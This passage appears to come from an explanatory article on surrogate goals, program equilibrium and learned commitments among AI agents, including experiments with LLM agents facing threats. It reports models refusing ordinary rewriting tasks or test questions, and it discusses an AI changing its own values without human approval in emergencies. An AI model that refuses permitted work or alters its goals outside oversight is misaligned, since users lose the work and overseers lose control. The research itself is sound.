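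The models needed help to behave sensibly even without a surrogate goal. In early trials, some never gave in to any threat, while others often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote long instructions with examples of threats to ignore and threats to take seriously. They then ran each scenario 20 times and compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat $1,000 burned as a threat exactly like $1,000 spent on harming the user.
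- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to give surrogate threats the answers that a model had given to the matching ordinary threats. In the main tests, the researchers trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
- A three-step method called the model separately for each step. The first call checked whether the text contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the second rewrote it as an ordinary threat of the same cost, and the third responded to the rewritten text.
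- The last method used the same three steps, but with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

In the three-step method, the model call that decides whether to give in receives neither the original threat nor any mention of surrogate goals. So if the first two steps work perfectly, the model must respond to surrogate and ordinary threats in the same way. With a single prompt, the fact that burning money does the user no real harm might make the model less likely to pay.

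The researchers measured success by squaring the difference between the rates at which the model gave in to the ordinary and surrogate threats, then averaging the results over all scenarios. They also subtracted the squared difference expected from chance. Suppose a model gives in to the ordinary threat in 14 of 20 runs and to the surrogate threat in 12. The squared difference is 0.01, but random variation alone would produce about 0.024 with so few runs, giving a corrected figure of −0.014. An average near or below zero means there was no detectable difference beyond chance. A true average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

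Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The comparison between the first two is limited because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and that model refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results covered just 55 of the 101 scenarios. The other models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are also several generations old.

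The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios, the model could prevent money from burning although nobody was making a threat. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the model's choices:

| Method | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | Slightly over 5% |
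| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without such reasoning | Over 10% |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and neither made models more likely to give in to pointless ones. Both also had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt greatly reduced Claude 3 Opus's test scores, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not reduce GPT-4's.

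These results show that a model can play the part of Bob's agent, but not that Alice would change her threat, because the scenarios contained no live threatener. The model could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business facing a negative advertising campaign might run positive advertisements in response. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

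### Whether the threatener would switch

Alice has to believe that Bob's agent cares about the burned money. She has reason to doubt this, because once she has switched, Bob would lose nothing instead of 2.1 if the agent refused. With the three-step method, he could make the agent refuse by secretly removing the step that rewrites the threat.

If Alice doesn't believe Bob, she will threaten the attack as before, and the agent will respond as before. Baumann points out that this is no worse for Bob than having no surrogate goal. He hoped that advanced AI systems might verify each other's goals by running accurate simulations, or that developers might build in surrogate goals from the start. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify only after the event. It finds that in some settings it is computationally hard even to determine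 whether a safe Pareto improvement exists.

An agent might also want to drop its surrogate goal to avoid threats against that goal, or protect it with another surrogate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, thought this made the approach fail. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals, perhaps by valuing them for their own sake, but he was not sure this would be satisfactory.

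Even if Alice believes Bob, the two threats in the example are worth exactly the same to her, so she has no reason to switch. A small error in the agent's behaviour could also make her go back to threatening the attack. If the agent paid only 67% of the time when she threatened to burn money, she would expect 1.68 instead of 1.8.

Bob could make the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for Alice to carry out. If her burning 0.9 had the same effect on his agent as an attack that cost her 1, her expected payoff from threatening to burn the money would be 1.83. Bob could also make the agent pay less often when she threatens the attack, say 65% of the time, which would reduce her expected payoff from that threat to 1.60. But if Alice overlooked the surrogate goal and threatened the attack anyway, the lower payment rate would raise Bob's expected loss from 5.1 to 5.45.

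Bob may not know what an attack would cost Alice. In *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), Baumann points out that the cost can depend on her reputation and on how third parties would react. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and Bob's agent treats Alice burning 1 unit of money as being as bad as the attack. Threatening to burn money is worth 1.8 to Alice. Threatening the attack is worth 1.95 to her if it would cost 0.5 and 1.65 if it would cost 1.5, so she switches to threatening to burn money only if the attack would cost 1.5.

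If Bob lowered the amount to just under 0.5, Alice would switch in both cases, but threatening him would become more profitable for her when an attack is expensive. As Baumann describes in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019), it is hard to redirect every threat to the surrogate goal without also making threats more attractive.

A surrogate threat that threateners lose little by carrying out could also bring in new threateners. Someone who risked prison for an attack might count carrying it out as a loss of 8, so threatening it would lose them 0.3 on average. Burning 1 is legal, and threatening to do that would gain them 1.8 on average. Bob would then lose 2.1 on average to a person who would otherwise have left him alone. Each threat he deflects saves him 3, so he still benefits overall if there are fewer than about 1.4 new threats for each deflected one. Carrying out the surrogate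 threat therefore needs to be about as bad for each threatener as carrying out the original threat, and how bad that is may change over time.

Alice might also threaten both goals at once to put as much pressure on the agent as possible. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that a threatener who wants more pressure can threaten to make a larger sphere, or burn more money, without adding a real attack. Surrogate goals are also harder to use against threats that affect several people. An attack on a warehouse that two companies share puts pressure on both, but burning money influences only a company whose agent counts it as a loss. Alice may therefore prefer to threaten the warehouse unless both companies adopt matching surrogate goals.

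### Programs that read each other's code

Agents may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use. One proposed solution uses programs that can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz studied such programs in *Program equilibrium* (2004), where each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input before choosing a move.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program causes the opponent to defect and gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, although both players still care only about their own payoffs.

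The comparison is fragile because two programs can behave identically and still differ by a single space. More flexible conditions can instead create an endless loop, in which A's commitment depends on B's, which depends on A's.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) used such programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* to study when selfish agents would each choose to adopt a safe Pareto improvement. A renegotiation program first makes the demand its owner would have made anyway. If the demands clash and the other agent also has a renegotiation program, both programs propose outcomes better for both agents than a breakdown. They accept one if their proposals match.

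Under the paper's assumptions, agents can choose a version that leaves each at least as well off as if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. If A demands 7 of the rebate of 10 and B demands 6, conceding would give A 4 and B 3. Each is therefore sure of at least that much instead of nothing, but the agents may still lose the remaining 3.

Such a guarantee could encourage B to demand more, because B would now lose less in a clash. A's program can prevent this by offering the fallback only if B would have made the same demand without it. A then has to verify how B's program would have responded in a situation that never occurred. DiGiovanni lists A's ability to do this among the assumptions that need more work, along with the agents committing simultaneously. He also writes that one of the paper's algorithms needs revision because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves it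 open to exploitation.

Renegotiation has an advantage over surrogate goals. *Update for readers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that an agent can renegotiate without changing its goals in general, and that changing them might have unwanted side effects.

Timing matters for both approaches. DiGiovanni considers two AI systems that could each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before learning what the other had done. If both did so, they might also rule out a later agreement to limit the damage. He suggests that a safety rule could also prevent such a remedy. An AI system forbidden to change its values without human approval would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal if it could not reach anyone. He proposes an exception for such emergencies, but that would mean trusting the system to recognise an emergency and to change only what it should.

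### Learning to make voluntary commitments

In the protocol from Zhu and colleagues, agents propose moves that become binding only if everyone accepts the joint plan. Agents do not have to reveal their code. Each agent learns three policies: what to propose, whether to accept the joint plan, and how to act if anyone rejects it.

The learning method, differentiable commitment learning, works as follows:

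1. The agents play many rounds, and each learns to estimate its long-term payoff from every combination of moves.
2. Each agent adjusts its policy for acting without a deal, using only the rounds in which someone rejected the plan.
3. Each agent adjusts its acceptance policy by comparing what it expects from the plan with what it expects without a deal.
4. Each agent adjusts its proposals towards those that increase its own payoff, taking into account how a different proposal would change the others' chances of accepting.

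The last step resembles opponent shaping, except that the agent tries to influence the others' current decisions rather than what they will learn. One version of the method also penalises proposals if the joint plan would leave any agent worse off than no deal would, so the agents do not learn their proposals purely from their own payoffs. Each agent can still reject any plan that would hurt it.

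In the researchers' prisoner's dilemma, each side gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other side gets −3. The agents learned to propose cooperation and accept it, but to defect whenever there was no deal. An agent gains nothing by proposing to defect alone, because the other agent rejects a plan that would give it −3, and both then defect and get −2. Agents that learned independently ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments. Agents with a mediator that maximised their combined payoff came second.

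The method also worked in a game on a line, where each step towards the other player's starting point raised an agent's payoff by 1 and lowered the other's by 2. Agents using the method learned to stay at their own ends, unlike those using the other methods.

Another game showed why the length of a commitment matters:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| A plays 2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

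Each agent does better by playing 2 whatever the other does, so both play 2 and get 0. No plan for a single round helps both, because one side would have to accept −1. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which earns each 1 over two rounds.

Zhu and colleagues also tested groups of up to ten agents that could contribute to a shared fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally. In a group of three, an agent that contributes 1 gets back only 0.5 from its own contribution, but if all three contribute 1, each gets back 1.5. With the penalty for harmful proposals, the agents accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time, and most contributed.

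The simulated environment enforced every agreement, so these experiments do not show how real companies would hold their agents to a plan. The games were also small, and agents could propose only specific moves. In one version, the agents estimated each other's policies instead of seeing them. They still learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but their behaviour fluctuated more before they did.

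### How the same commitments support extortion

A program that cooperates only if the other side does has the same form as one that attacks unless the other side pays. A binding program would make Alice's threat to attack credible. Suppose that she and Bob submit their programs simultaneously. Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob's program pays if threatened | Bob's program never pays |
|---|---|---|
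| Alice's program attacks unless paid | 3, −3 | −1, −10 |
| Alice's program makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium Alice threatens and Bob pays, and in another Bob never pays and Alice makes no threat. The ability to commit supports both equilibria, and neither player can be sure which one the other expects. If Alice threatens when Bob has committed to refusing, they get the worst outcome. A surrogate goal is meant to make that outcome harmless.

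Programs that read each other's code can enforce more deals, but those deals are not necessarily fair. Such programs can enforce a very unequal split of the rebate, as any other binding demand can.

The protocol from Zhu and colleagues offers less support for extortion because it binds agents only to plans that everyone has accepted. Alice cannot use it to commit to attacking if Bob rejects her plan. After a rejection, she is free to choose, and in a single encounter she would do better not to attack. In repeated encounters, she might still learn to attack after each rejection if this made Bob more likely to accept her next plan.
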